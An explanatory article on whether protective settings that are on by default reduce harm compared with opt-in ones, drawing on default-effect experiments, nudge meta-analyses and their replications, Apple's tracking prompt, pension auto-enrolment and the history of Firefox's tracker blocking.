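# Default-on and opt-in safeguards: do protective settings enabled out of the box change outcomes in AI assistants?

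## What a default setting is and how to tell whether it works

A default setting is the option that applies when a person makes no choice. All software has defaults, because a program has to behave in some way before anyone changes its settings. Some settings are safeguards. For example, a web browser can block the trackers that follow people from site to site, and an AI assistant can screen out violent content or ask permission before it deletes a file. The product's maker decides whether a safeguard is on from the start or stays off until the user turns it on. Psychologists and economists have studied decisions of this kind for decades, mostly in pensions, insurance and organ donation, and have repeatedly found that people tend to keep whatever setting they start with. Whether keeping a safeguard on reduces harm depends on how well it works, for whom, and who was likely to suffer or cause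 harm without it.

Pigeon, an invented messaging app, has a scam filter that hides incoming messages that look like fraud. If the filter runs from first use and the user can switch it off, it is default-on. If it does nothing until the user switches it on, it is opt-in. Pigeon could also use an active choice, where the sign-up screen offers "filter on" and "filter off" with neither preselected, and the user must pick one to continue. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, used a question of this sort in one of their consent experiments, and their software repeated it to anyone who tried to skip it. If Pigeon runs the filter on every child's account and the child cannot turn it off, the filter is a locked protection.

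A locked protection is not a default. As Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) observe in *Partitioning Default Effects*, defaults by definition leave people free to choose something else, and the child on Pigeon has no other option. If a parent can lift the lock from their own account, the same filter is default-on for the parent and locked for the child. Whether a setting is a default therefore depends on who can change it. Findings about how many people keep a default don't apply to people who cannot change the setting.

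### Why people stay with the default

Defaults have a large average effect on choices, but the effect varies widely. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. When the choice was a plain yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from no effect, and in two the default seems to have made people less likely to choose the option.

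Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults stick. The first is effort, because a Pigeon user who wants a different filter setting has to work out which one she wants and then find the menu. The second is implied endorsement, since she may suppose that the company chose the setting because it is sensible. The third is reference dependence, the tendency to treat the current state as the starting point and judge changes as gains or losses. A user who begins with the filter on thinks of switching it off as giving up protection, but if it had been off at the start, she might have thought of switching it on as letting a machine read her messages.

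Dinner and colleagues tried to separate the three explanations with an experiment about light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their renovated home with one type of bulb and would swap it for the other without charging for labour. When the efficient bulbs were already in place, 20% chose the old incandescent kind; when the incandescent bulbs were in place, 44% did. In this first experiment, neither the effort people reported nor their sense of what the contractor wanted predicted who kept the default. The order and balance of their thoughts did predict it, because people tended to list the good points of the installed bulb first and to list more of them. In a later experiment, the researchers had some participants begin with the case for the other bulb, and the default effect nearly disappeared.

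That is good evidence for reference dependence, though switching took very little effort in that scenario. Changing a setting three menus deep in a phone app takes more. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults worked better when the design suggested that the default was recommended or was the status quo, but found no such pattern for designs that made the default the easier choice. They caution against reading much into this null result, because they relied on two coders' ratings of each study and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Some defaults outside the laboratory are hard to change. Chile used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box, but later required a notarised statement.

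What a designer should do depends on why users keep the default. If Pigeon's users keep it because switching takes effort, Dinner and colleagues would have the company make switching easier and set the default to whatever people would choose without one. If users take the default as advice, the company should either endorse it or tell them that it is not a recommendation. If the default shapes what users want, asking them what they want is little help in choosing it, and the company has to predict which setting will leave them better off.

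People readily leave some defaults. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) distinguishes the effort of switching, which keeps people in a default, from the effort of learning enough to switch wisely, which may not. People can leave a default without knowing what they are giving up, and the paper calls defaults of this type "slippery". Its main example is retirement saving, where around 60% of employees left a default of saving nothing and a similar share left a default of saving 3% of pay, mostly without the information they needed to decide. Similarly, a user could easily turn off Pigeon's filter after it hides one genuine message from her bank, and never learn how many frauds it had been catching.

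### From coverage to harm

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of users, or of uses, for which a safeguard is active. Effectiveness is the share of harm that it prevents where it is active. The outcome is the harm that still occurs, which for Pigeon would be something like the money its users lose to scams. A company can quickly measure coverage from its own server data, but the outcome is much harder to measure. Counting the messages that the filter hid is not a substitute, because that number rises with coverage whether or not anyone would have fallen for them.

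If every user carries the same risk, a simple formula connects the three. The users without the filter suffer their full share of the harm, which is (1 − coverage). Those with the filter suffer their share reduced by its effectiveness, which is coverage × (1 − effectiveness). Adding the two gives:

remaining harm = baseline harm × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

Epidemiologists use the same formula for vaccines, and call the proportion of harm averted the prevented fraction. In *Impact of Influenza Vaccination on the Burden of Severe Influenza*, Mazagatos, Delgado-Sanz and colleagues (2023) used hospital cases among people over 65 in Spain to estimate how many there would have been without vaccination. Coverage in this group had stayed between 54% and 58% for years. Assuming the vaccine was 74% effective against admission to intensive care, they concluded that it had prevented about 40% of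 these admissions. Coverage was much the same in the calculation for hospital admissions in general, but the vaccine was less effective against them and prevented between 11% and 26%, depending on the season.

Suppose Pigeon has a baseline harm of 100, spread evenly across users, and a filter that stops half of the harm for anyone who has it on. If the filter is opt-in and 20% of users turn it on, the remaining harm is 100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 90. If it is default-on and everyone keeps it, the remaining harm is 100 × (1 − 1 × 0.5), or 50. Changing the default takes one line of configuration and removes 40 units of harm.

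But risk is rarely spread evenly. Suppose the 20% who opt in are the people scammers target most, and they suffer half of all the harm. The opt-in filter then halves their 50 units of harm, which lowers the total from 100 to 75. Default-on still lowers it to 50, so the improvement over opt-in is 25 units rather than 40. If the people who opt in are instead the cautious ones who would never have clicked on the link, the opt-in filter prevents almost no harm, and changing the default helps more than the simple formula suggests.

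Weighting coverage by risk fixes this problem. Stansfield, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated impact of long‐acting injectable PrEP in South Africa*, call the weighted figure effective coverage. They compared three models of an injection that prevents HIV infection. In each, 5% of uninfected adults received it, with priority for those most exposed. That 5% amounted to 49% effective coverage in one model, 18% in another and 8% in the third, because the models differed in how concentrated the risk was and how accurately the programme reached the people at highest risk. The projected share of infections averted fell in the same order, from 43% to 10%. These are simulations, but they show that coverage alone can be a poor guide to impact. In Pigeon's second example, the 20% who opt in amount to 50% effective coverage, and replacing 0.2 with 0.5 in the formula gives the correct 75.

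A safeguard's effectiveness can also vary between people. Changing it from opt-in to default-on affects only the compliers, the people who have the protection when it is on by default but would not have opted in. It makes no difference to users who would have switched the safeguard on anyway or who will switch it off regardless. The change therefore reduces total harm by the compliers' share of that harm multiplied by the safeguard's effectiveness for them.

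Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2017), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, measured the effect of a default in an experiment with electricity customers in Sacramento. The utility had a pricing plan that charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the normal rate, between 4 and 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer, and slightly less than the normal rate the rest of the time. It invited one random group to join and enrolled another automatically with the right to leave. About 20% of the first group joined, after two mailings, a notice on the door and a long telephone campaign, while 96% of the second group stayed in. Average use during the expensive hours, counting every household whether or not it took part, fell by 0.130 kilowatt-hours in the opt-in group and by 0.299 in the automatically enrolled group.

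So coverage rose almost fivefold, but the outcome only a little more than doubled. Households that joined voluntarily cut their use by 0.664 kilowatt-hours, while the compliers (Fowlie and colleagues call them "complacents") cut theirs by 0.233. The default was still clearly worthwhile, since compliers made up about three-quarters of the population. The drop-off would probably be smaller for a scam filter, which works without any action from the user, than for a price that the user has to notice and respond to. Safeguards that show a warning and leave the rest to the user are probably closer to the electricity case.

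### Protecting users and stopping them

So far Pigeon's filter has protected its users from other people. Suppose the company adds a second filter that checks outgoing messages, to stop people from using Pigeon to run scams. This filter is also on by default, and users can switch it off. Say that 2% of users are scammers who cause 80 of every 100 units of harm, and that they switch the filter off. Everyone else leaves it on. They cause the other 20 units, perhaps by forwarding fraudulent links in good faith, and the filter halves that to 10. Total harm falls from 100 units to 90.

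Coverage in this example is 98%, so the simple formula would give a remaining harm of 51. But effective coverage is only 20%, because the people whose coverage matters most are the ones with a reason to opt out. With the incoming filter, a user who turns it off bears most of the harm herself, so her interests align with the designer's. The three reasons for stickiness have little effect on a determined fraudster, who will find the menu, does not care what the company recommends, and already knows what he wants.

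The outgoing filter still catches careless people, and some who would do harm on impulse but won't look for a way to turn it off. But to stop people who intend harm, Pigeon needs a protection they cannot turn off. Even then, some of them will move to another app, so the harm on Pigeon would fall by more than total harm would.

### How to find out

Comparing people who use a safeguard with people who don't is a weak test of whether it works when users choose it themselves, because of self-selection. Pigeon could accurately report that users who opted in to the filter lose half as much money to scams as the others, and the filter could still be useless. People who look for a scam filter probably differ from other users in how careful they are, how much they know about fraud and how often scammers contact them.

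Comparing people who opt in to a programme with people who don't can mislead badly, as Jones, Molitor and Reif showed in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*. They set up a wellness programme at the University of Illinois, with health screenings and fitness activities, and randomly chose which of 4,834 employees to invite. They found no significant difference in medical spending between everyone they had invited and everyone they had not. Among those invited, employees who took part spent $138 a month less than those who declined, but in the year before the programme began they had already been spending $1,384 a year less, or about $115 a month. The health-policy blog The Incidental Economist gives figures for running that show the same pattern. Of the participants, 9.2% entered a local race, compared with 3.3% of non-participants, while the rates in the two randomly assigned groups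 were 6.5% and 6%.

A randomised rollout avoids the problem. Pigeon would switch the filter on for a randomly chosen half of its new accounts and leave it off for the other half. Each half should then contain about the same mix of careful and careless people. The company has to compare losses across everyone in each half, including those who later changed the setting, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. Dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in coverage then gives the average effect on compliers. In the Sacramento experiment that is 0.169 divided by 0.76, or about 0.22 kilowatt-hours, close to the 0.233 that Fowlie and colleagues obtained from their full model.

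The division is valid only if the assignment affects people only through the setting. If a notice about the new filter makes users more or less wary of scams in general, the result will include the notice's effect as well as the filter's. Spillovers can also distort the result, because scammers who fail with one half of Pigeon's accounts may put more work into the other half, which would make the filter look better than it is.

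Companies often change a default for everybody at once, so the natural test is to compare harm before and after. This avoids comparing people who chose the setting with people who didn't, but the result also includes the effect of anything else that changed around the same time. Suppose losses on Pigeon fall from 50 to 30 per thousand users after the switch. If they also fell from 50 to 40 among similar users whose setting didn't change, then the filter accounts for 10 of the 20, provided that losses in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Fowlie and colleagues added this kind of check to their randomised experiment by comparing each group's change since the summer of 2011 with the change among customers the utility had left alone. A comparison group is harder to find when a company changes the default for all its users, as Mozilla did with tracking cookies in Firefox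 in 2019, because the people still on the old version are those who haven't updated their software, and they are not a random sample.

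## What privacy experiments say about defaults

Around 2000, websites that wanted to send people marketing email usually asked with a single tick-box, and the site decided whether leaving it untouched meant yes or no. Many people never noticed the question. Johnson and colleagues cite research by the firm Cyber Dialogue in which 69% of American internet users did not know how they had ended up on email lists.

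"Opt-in" and "opt-out" have opposite meanings for consent and for safeguards. If a site needs someone to opt in before it may write to them, their protection from unwanted mail is default-on, whereas if it may write until they opt out, they have to ask for that protection.

### One question, four versions

Johnson and colleagues compared opt-in and opt-out defaults with 277 members of the Virtual Test Market, a panel of more than 25,000 web users. At the end of a health survey, each person saw one of four versions of a question about further surveys, chosen at random. The opt-in version was an empty box labelled "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2% agreed to be contacted. The opt-out version was an empty box labelled "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and 96.3% left it empty, which counted as agreement. If we treat not being contacted as a safeguard against unwanted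 mail, it covered 52% of people when it was on by default and 4% when they had to ask for it.

But the two versions differ in wording as well as default, so the default alone may not explain the 48-point gap. The other two versions used the same labels with the box already ticked, which reversed what would happen if the person did nothing. Agreement was 73.8% when "Notify me" was already ticked and 69.2% when "Do NOT notify me" was. Averaged over the four versions, changing the default moved agreement by about 26 points and changing the wording moved it by about 22, so the wording accounted for a little under half of the gap.

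Inattention cannot be the whole explanation either. When the boxes were ticked in advance, both results came out at around 70%. If nobody had read the question, the two results would have swapped. Johnson and colleagues suggest that some people realise there is a decision to make when they see a box already ticked.

Their next experiment, with 235 members of the same panel, replaced the box with "yes" and "no" buttons so that they could also test an active choice, with neither button preselected. When the question was "Notify me about more health surveys", 59.9% agreed if "no" was preselected, 89.2% if "yes" was, and 88.5% if neither was. The active choice gave almost the same result as preselecting "yes". Johnson and colleagues are wary of treating the 88.5% as a true preference that would carry over to privacy, because these people had volunteered for a survey panel and mostly liked the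 idea of more surveys. In *On Site*, a shorter account of the work in Communications of the ACM, they nevertheless recommend the active choice for privacy questions, and say that a site should preferably collect no data until it has a definite answer.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

The original samples were small, with about 39 people for each version of the button question. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) registered their analysis plan in advance and repeated that experiment with 1,920 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Overall, 61.1% agreed to further surveys when refusing was the default and 60.5% when agreeing was, so the default effect had disappeared. The wording now made a very large difference.

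| Question | Preselected answer | Agreed, Johnson and colleagues | Agreed, Chandrashekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | Refuse | 59.9% | 88.6% |
| "Notify me" | None | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| "Notify me" | Agree | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Refuse | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | None | 70.8% | 25.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Agree | 76.9% | 27.6% |

Many of these people probably misread the negative question, since it is hard to believe that about 90% wanted more surveys under one wording and under 30% under the other. Somebody who wants the surveys and clicks "yes" next to "Do NOT notify me" is recorded as refusing. Chandrashekar and colleagues consider confusion an unlikely explanation, partly because agreement was similarly low in all three negative versions. But misreading the label would lower agreement in all three, whichever button was preselected.

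That leaves the positive wording as the cleaner test, and there the default had a small effect in the expected direction, of 4.5 points. Mechanical Turk workers earn money from surveys, and 88.6% of them said yes even when they had to change the preselected answer to do so. The default could therefore have decided the answer for at most 11.4% of the sample. The replication is good evidence that a default does little when nearly everyone has a clear reason to choose one option, but weaker evidence about settings that people have never thought about.

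The replication did not cover the tick-box experiment, so it does not directly refute the 48.2% and 96.3% figures. Those figures are still based on the 134 people who saw the two versions.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated a much better-known 2003 experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, in which participants imagine that they have moved to a new state and must confirm or change their status as an organ donor. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that in the original, 82% chose to donate when that was the default, 79% when they had to make an active choice, and 42% when the default was not to donate. In the replication, the figures were 73.5%, 69.7% and 62.5%. The effect replicated, but the gap between the two defaults shrank from 40 points to 11.

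In a third test, half of the sample was asked whether they would like more information about organ donation. The paper's abstract reports no default effect, but this is inconsistent with its results section, where 50.2% agreed when they had to opt out and 37.3% agreed when they had to opt in.

Active choice produced results much closer to the "yes" default than to the "no" default in both the organ-donation experiments and the original button experiment with the positive wording. If that holds for safeguards that most people want, asking everyone could protect nearly as many people as switching the safeguard on for them. Asking would also record each person's decision. However, it adds a question to the sign-up screen, which people may answer carelessly if there are many others.

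### How far to trust the averages

Results from single experiments vary this much partly by chance, which is a reason to pool them. The average of 27 percentage points from Jachimowicz and colleagues comes from the 38 datasets in their collection with a yes-or-no choice. Across all 58 datasets, they found a standardised effect (*d*) of 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83, so the default moved the average choice by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Effects were larger for consumer decisions and smaller for environmental ones. Their search ended in May 2017, so their analysis does not include the replications above.

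An average of published studies will be too high if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. They estimated that eight studies were missing, but on the side of larger effects, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. A second test found no significant asymmetry. They advise caution about these checks because the studies differ so much. They attribute 98% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than sampling error.

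Publication bias has been disputed more fiercely in the wider literature on nudges. A nudge is a change to how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open, such as a default, a reminder, a label or the order of dishes on a menu. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Two critical letters followed in the same journal. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the data by averaging over several models of how results go missing, and the estimate fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and got an average of about zero.

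Maier and colleagues found strong evidence of no average effect for nudges that give people information, and moderate evidence of no average effect for those that help people follow through on an intention, such as reminders. Defaults belong to a third group, which changes the structure of the choice. Correction lowered this group's average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of plausible values from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if there was an average effect as if there was none. Their analysis therefore doesn't settle whether structural nudges work on average, and it didn't estimate defaults separately.

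An average over such different studies may also be meaningless. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) looked up the most extreme studies in the collection. The largest effect on food choices, a *d* of 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told them it had involved no nudging. The smallest effect was −0.24, from a menu that put vegetarian dishes in a separate section, and averaging it with the pasta result would be of little use to someone planning a new menu.

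Joe and colleagues also doubt the corrected averages. Maier and colleagues' result for finance implies that every financial nudge has a true effect of zero, including a well-known default in car insurance. In Pennsylvania, drivers had the full right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for that right, and 20% did. Joe and colleagues point out that publication bias can also make effects look too small, since researchers may not test defaults whose effects everyone already expects.

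Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes the statistical objection further. Of the effects that Mertens and colleagues collected, 91% were positive. The two correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if they place its centre near zero, they also imply that a great many negative results went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. Even in the correction models, the positive true effects average 0.26 in one and 0.44 in the other.

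Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants. Its small positive average effect also became indistinguishable from zero after correction. The same objection applies, because the synthesis averages over an even wider range of interventions.

None of this gives much reason to doubt that defaults can change choices. The Sacramento electricity experiment, for example, was large and randomised, and it involved people's real bills. But the 27-point average is a poor forecast for any particular setting, because the effects in the experiments described so far range from almost nothing to Sacramento's 76-point gap. How much people already care about the choice seems to matter a good deal.

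### Preselected options in an online shop

*Research into Potentially Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), which Alma Economics produced for the UK Department for Business and Trade, gives a better idea of how defaults work on an ordinary screen, where people are trying to do something else. The study began with a review of the checkout process on 558 popular shopping sites and apps. About half of them used at least one default, and about 64% of the defaults steered people towards an option that was cheaper or cost about the same.

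The researchers then built an imitation of a well-known shopping site and randomly divided 5,889 participants between versions of it. Some participants had to choose a delivery option and others a protection plan for the product. For each choice, a control group made an active choice, and a second group found the more expensive option already selected. A third group saw what the report calls a "mimicking" default, where formatting or placement made the more expensive option look selected but participants still had to pick one.

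Preselection made people 60% more likely to take the expensive protection plan and 70% more likely to take the expensive delivery. These are relative increases, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage points in the other studies. The mimicking default had no effect on which option people chose. This suggests that highlighting the safer option in a menu may achieve very little compared with preselecting it.

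Participants who saw a preselected option also finished their shopping in 12% less time, which fits the idea that some of them avoided making a decision. Most did not feel bad about their choice, but those who had seen a preselected option were less likely to say they would make the same choice again. Older people were more likely to end up with the expensive default.

Alma Economics also report that people who noticed the default were 31% less likely to choose the expensive option than those who didn't, and infer that making defaults more noticeable would weaken their effect. But noticing was not randomly assigned, and careful shoppers are probably more likely both to spot a preselected box and to untick it.

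### Does it help to tell people?

In the experiments in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar randomly assigned some participants to read a notice before choosing. The notice told them what the default was and how it was meant to influence them.

In one experiment, researchers asked 363 students to imagine joining a social network called The Meter and to decide whether to share four kinds of information with each of five audiences, for 20 choices in all. Students who started with nothing shared ended up sharing 4.8 items on average, compared with 6.4 for those who started with everything shared. A notice made no detectable difference to how much students shared or to the gap between the two groups.

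The default had a real but small effect of 1.6 items out of 20. Students who started with all 20 boxes ticked cleared nearly 14 of them. The sign-up was imaginary, and they had the whole list in front of them and nothing else to do. People who join a real network rarely see every sharing setting on one page, so the result probably understates how many would keep a permissive default.

Other experiments in the series involved real consequences. Steffel and colleagues offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at a university, with a sign saying whether it came with whipped cream by default. When that was the only sign, 100% had cream if it was the default and 6% if it was not. When a second sign explained the default's purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%. The researchers also offered online workers optional surveys for two cents each. Workers completed an average of 9.6 surveys when the full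 set was the default and 7.0 when they had to add the extra ones themselves. Again, explaining the default's purpose did not shrink the difference.

The notice did change what people thought of whoever had set the default. In an imaginary flat rental, participants judged the landlord's behaviour more ethical if he explained the default before they chose rather than afterwards, and they were more willing to deal with him again, even when he admitted he wanted a tax break. In another version, where the upgrades mainly benefited the landlord, people who read the notice chose fewer of them. The drop was similar under both defaults, so the gap between opt-in and opt-out stayed about the same.

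Getting people to think about both options did weaken the default. Before choosing, some participants wrote a short note on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each of 14 features. This reduced the gap between the two defaults from 4.4 features to 2.4. Making people wait at least a minute before answering had no such effect. These results agree with the light-bulb experiment by Dinner and colleagues, where the default lost most of its effect when people considered the other bulb first.

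Given this finding, companies can tell users that a safeguard is on by default and why, and should expect to lose few users by doing so. The finding also means that a disclosure notice is a weak remedy for a default that serves the company at the user's expense.

### From consent to harm

All of these experiments measure what people choose. The evidence on whether anyone is better off afterwards comes from outside the laboratory.

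Apple changed a privacy default on iPhones in April 2021, when it began enforcing App Tracking Transparency with iOS 14.5. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps and build a profile of its owner. Apps could previously read this identifier unless the owner had found the setting that withheld it. Now, an app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites has to show a prompt with two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". The prompt asks for an active choice, but the default is now protective, because the app doesn't get the identifier if the person doesn't allow tracking or the app never asks.

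Published consent rates vary widely depending on how consent is counted. The analytics company Flurry reported shortly after the release that about 4% of American users allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising results, later reported that a little under half of people who saw a prompt consented. By either count, far fewer people could be tracked than when tracking was on by default.

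Coverage of the protection therefore rose sharply. It is less certain how well the protection works, because the phone can withhold the identifier but cannot block every other way of recognising a device. Apple's rules forbid those other methods, but Apple has to catch the apps that use them.

Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, examined whether the policy reduced harm. They reasoned that less tracking might mean less fraud, because scammers can use leaked or traded personal data to find and deceive their targets. Since the policy applied to iPhones but not Android phones, they compared consumer complaints to federal agencies from American postal areas with many iPhone users and areas with few, before and after the change. They estimated that a 10% increase in the share of iPhone users went with about 3% fewer financial fraud complaints.

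This is unusually direct evidence because it connects a privacy default to money that people lose. The comparison group is its weak point. Areas with many iPhones tend to be richer, and their fraud complaints might have changed differently even without the policy, because the pandemic disrupted both spending and fraud. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, since many victims never report fraud. The result makes it plausible that the policy reduced harm, but a single study of this kind can't establish by how much.

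Retirement saving has a longer record, and it shows how a large first effect can shrink. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a pension plan that takes contributions from each paycheck. In the best-known early study, by Madrian and Shea in 2001, participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86% when the company enrolled them automatically. Measured by participation, this is one of the most successful defaults on record, but a pension plan is meant to leave people with more money in old age.

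Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed savings in nine of these plans over a longer period. Employees often change jobs, many before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and they withdraw a large share of the money in their accounts when they leave. Some employers also raise the contribution rate each year by default, but many employees opt out of the increases. After accounting for all of this, Choi and colleagues estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income and the automatic increases by another 0.3%.

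## Tracker blocking in Firefox Focus and the other Firefox browsers

Mozilla began blocking tracking cookies by default for new Firefox users in June 2019, and it used the same pension plans as its example. Mozilla's *When it comes to privacy, default settings matter!* argues that few American workers joined the plans before automatic enrolment because joining was too much trouble, even though they cared about retirement, and that people leave their privacy settings alone for similar reasons. Firefox is a useful case because Mozilla moved this safeguard from opt-in to default-on in stages and published some figures as it did so.

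Firefox Focus, a phone browser, blocks trackers by default, and the other Firefox browsers now do too. Firefox for iPhone and iPad has done so since 2018, and Firefox for desktop computers and Android has blocked tracking cookies by default for everyone since September 2019. Some outdated descriptions still say that users of these browsers have to switch the blocking on. However, the desktop default is weaker than the protection in Focus, and the stronger version is still opt-in.

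### How a browser blocks a tracker

Most web pages load content from several companies' servers. A newspaper's server sends the article, and the browser then requests an advert, a video player or an analytics script from other companies. Each company's reply can include a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with every later request to that company. A company with a script on thousands of sites can use its cookie to recognise the browser on all of them and build a record of what the person reads.

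Firefox's first defence against trackers, Tracking Protection, blocked requests to them. *Tracking Protection in Firefox For Privacy and Performance* (Kontaxis and Chew) describes how it worked at the start of 2015. Firefox checked each request against a list of about 1,500 tracking domains, taken from a longer list by the privacy company Disconnect. It cancelled any request that matched before data left the computer, so the tracker received no record of the visit. Firefox updated the list every 45 minutes so that errors could be corrected quickly.

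The later version, Enhanced Tracking Protection, blocks the cookie. The request goes through and the advert or video appears, but Firefox neither sends the tracker its old cookie nor lets it store a new one. The tracker can still record that somebody at a certain network address loaded something. It loses its easiest way of linking that visit to others, but it can try harder ones, such as fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its particular combination of settings and hardware.

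Blocking requests is the stronger protection. When Kontaxis and Chew loaded 200 popular news sites with and without it, blocking cut the number of cookies from 4,006 to 1,300. The typical page also loaded 44% faster because the browser had less to fetch. The ad blocker Adblock Plus, with its standard lists, cut the number of cookies only to 2,398.

Kontaxis and Chew picked news sites because those sites depend on advertising, and they carry more trackers than most pages people visit. In two weeks of real browsing by people who had turned on tracking protection, only 14% of page loads contained anything on the blocklist.

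Blocking a request can break parts of a page. A login form or video player stops working if it depends on a script from a listed domain. Blocking only the cookie causes this less often, and it leaves most adverts in place.

### Which browsers had it on

| Date | Where | Setting | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Focus, at first a blocker for Safari on iPhones and later a browser | On by default | Requests |
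| 2015 | Private windows in desktop Firefox | On by default | Requests |
| Late 2017 | Ordinary windows in desktop Firefox | Opt-in | Requests |
| April 2018 | Firefox for iPhone and iPad | On by default | Requests |
| October 2018 | Ordinary windows in desktop Firefox | Opt-in | Cookies |
| June 2019 | New Firefox users | On by default | Cookies |
| September 2019 | All users on desktop and Android | On by default | Cookies |

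Even Focus has never blocked every tracker by default. It blocks advertising, analytics and social media trackers, but not a category it calls "other content trackers", which includes things like embedded videos and photo slideshows. Mozilla warns on its help page for Focus that blocking these may stop many sites from working properly.

Private windows are harder to classify as default-on or opt-in. Tracker blocking starts automatically in them, but someone has to open one first, and people mostly do that to keep a visit out of the browser's history. In June 2019 Mozilla reported that nearly a quarter of Firefox page loads were in private windows. So if we count pages rather than people, a fair amount of browsing already had the stronger protection while ordinary windows had none by default.

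On phones, Firefox first turned on tracker blocking by default in its iPhone version. Mozilla's *Latest Firefox for iOS Now Available with Tracking Protection by Default* announced the change about six months after the feature became available there as an option. Firefox for Android still blocked trackers only in private tabs at that point, according to Naked Security's *Tracking protection in Firefox for iOS now on by default*.

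Today, desktop Firefox offers two ready-made levels of protection, Standard and Strict, along with a Custom setting. Mozilla's *Enhanced Tracking Protection in Firefox for desktop* confirms that new installations start on Standard. Mozilla's *Privacy Capabilities Overview*, a page that a script generates from the browser's own settings files, gives the differences in detail. These are the main ones for ordinary windows:

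| Protection | Standard (default) | Strict (opt-in) |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies from known trackers | Blocked | Blocked |
| Requests to known fingerprinters and cryptominers | Blocked | Blocked |
| Requests to other known trackers | Allowed | Blocked |
| Extra defences against fingerprinting | Off | On |
| Removal of tracking codes from web addresses | Off | On |
| Exceptions that fix minor problems on websites | On | Off |

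(Cryptominers are scripts that use a visitor's computer to generate cryptocurrency for somebody else.)

Standard has become stronger since 2019. It now includes Total Cookie Protection, which confines each cookie to the site where it was created, so even a tracker missing from Disconnect's list can't use one cookie to follow a person between sites. Focus has always provided the protection in the third row of the table, but desktop Firefox users still have to turn it on outside private windows.

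### How many people switched it on themselves

Hardly anyone turned on Firefox's Tracking Protection when it was off by default. Kontaxis and Chew found it on in about 0.5% of sessions in Firefox Nightly, the browser's earliest test version, which attracts its most technical users. At the time, the setting was on a hidden page of advanced options. In 2017, Mozilla staff planning an experiment put its use at 1.5% of sessions.

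Mozilla then added the option to the ordinary privacy menu. About nine months later, in August 2018, 1.2% of desktop users had turned it on for all their browsing, according to Knight's *Mozilla shares data on how Firefox users are using its browser*. gHacks' *Mozilla publishes Firefox Public Data Report* gave 1.3% from the same source at around the same time. Desktop Firefox had 256 million monthly users, so either figure is about three million people.

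These figures understate how many people had gone looking for protection. Knight also reports that 9.3% of users had installed Adblock Plus and 3.2% had uBlock Origin, another blocker, and people with either one had less reason to look for Mozilla's setting. The numbers also come from usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla, and Mozilla's *Let's be Transparent* (2018) notes that users can switch this reporting off. People who care enough about privacy to turn on tracker blocking are probably also more likely to do that, which removes them from the count. Still, 1.2% would have to be a very large undercount for the true share of users to be substantial.

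Mozilla's *The Path to Enhanced Tracking Protection* (2018) attributes the low uptake to people wanting these protections but not understanding the threats or the options well enough to turn them on. If that's right, learning which setting to change was a bigger obstacle than the effort of changing it, and moving the setting to a better menu could have only a limited benefit.

Mozilla made the last switch in September 2019. *Today’s Firefox Blocks Third-Party Tracking Cookies and Cryptomining by Default* said that "over 20%" of Firefox users already had Enhanced Tracking Protection on, and that the company expected to protect 100% from then on. These figures are not exact measures of opt-in and default-on coverage, respectively.

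The 20% included everyone who had installed Firefox since June and so had the protection by default. Mozilla didn't say how many of the rest had chosen it, but even if voluntary use had doubled since August 2018, it would have accounted for only about an eighth of the 20%. The figure therefore mostly reflects three months of the new default, and far fewer people used the protection when it was opt-in.

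The 100% figure was a forecast made on the day of release. Actual coverage was probably a little lower, because some people don't update their browser for months, some had custom settings, and anyone could turn the protection off, either everywhere or for a single site. There's some reason to think few people switched it off. Kontaxis and Chew found that Nightly users who had turned on the older, more disruptive version disabled it on only about 1% of the page loads where it had something to block. But those users had chosen the feature, so they may have tolerated more disruption than most people would.

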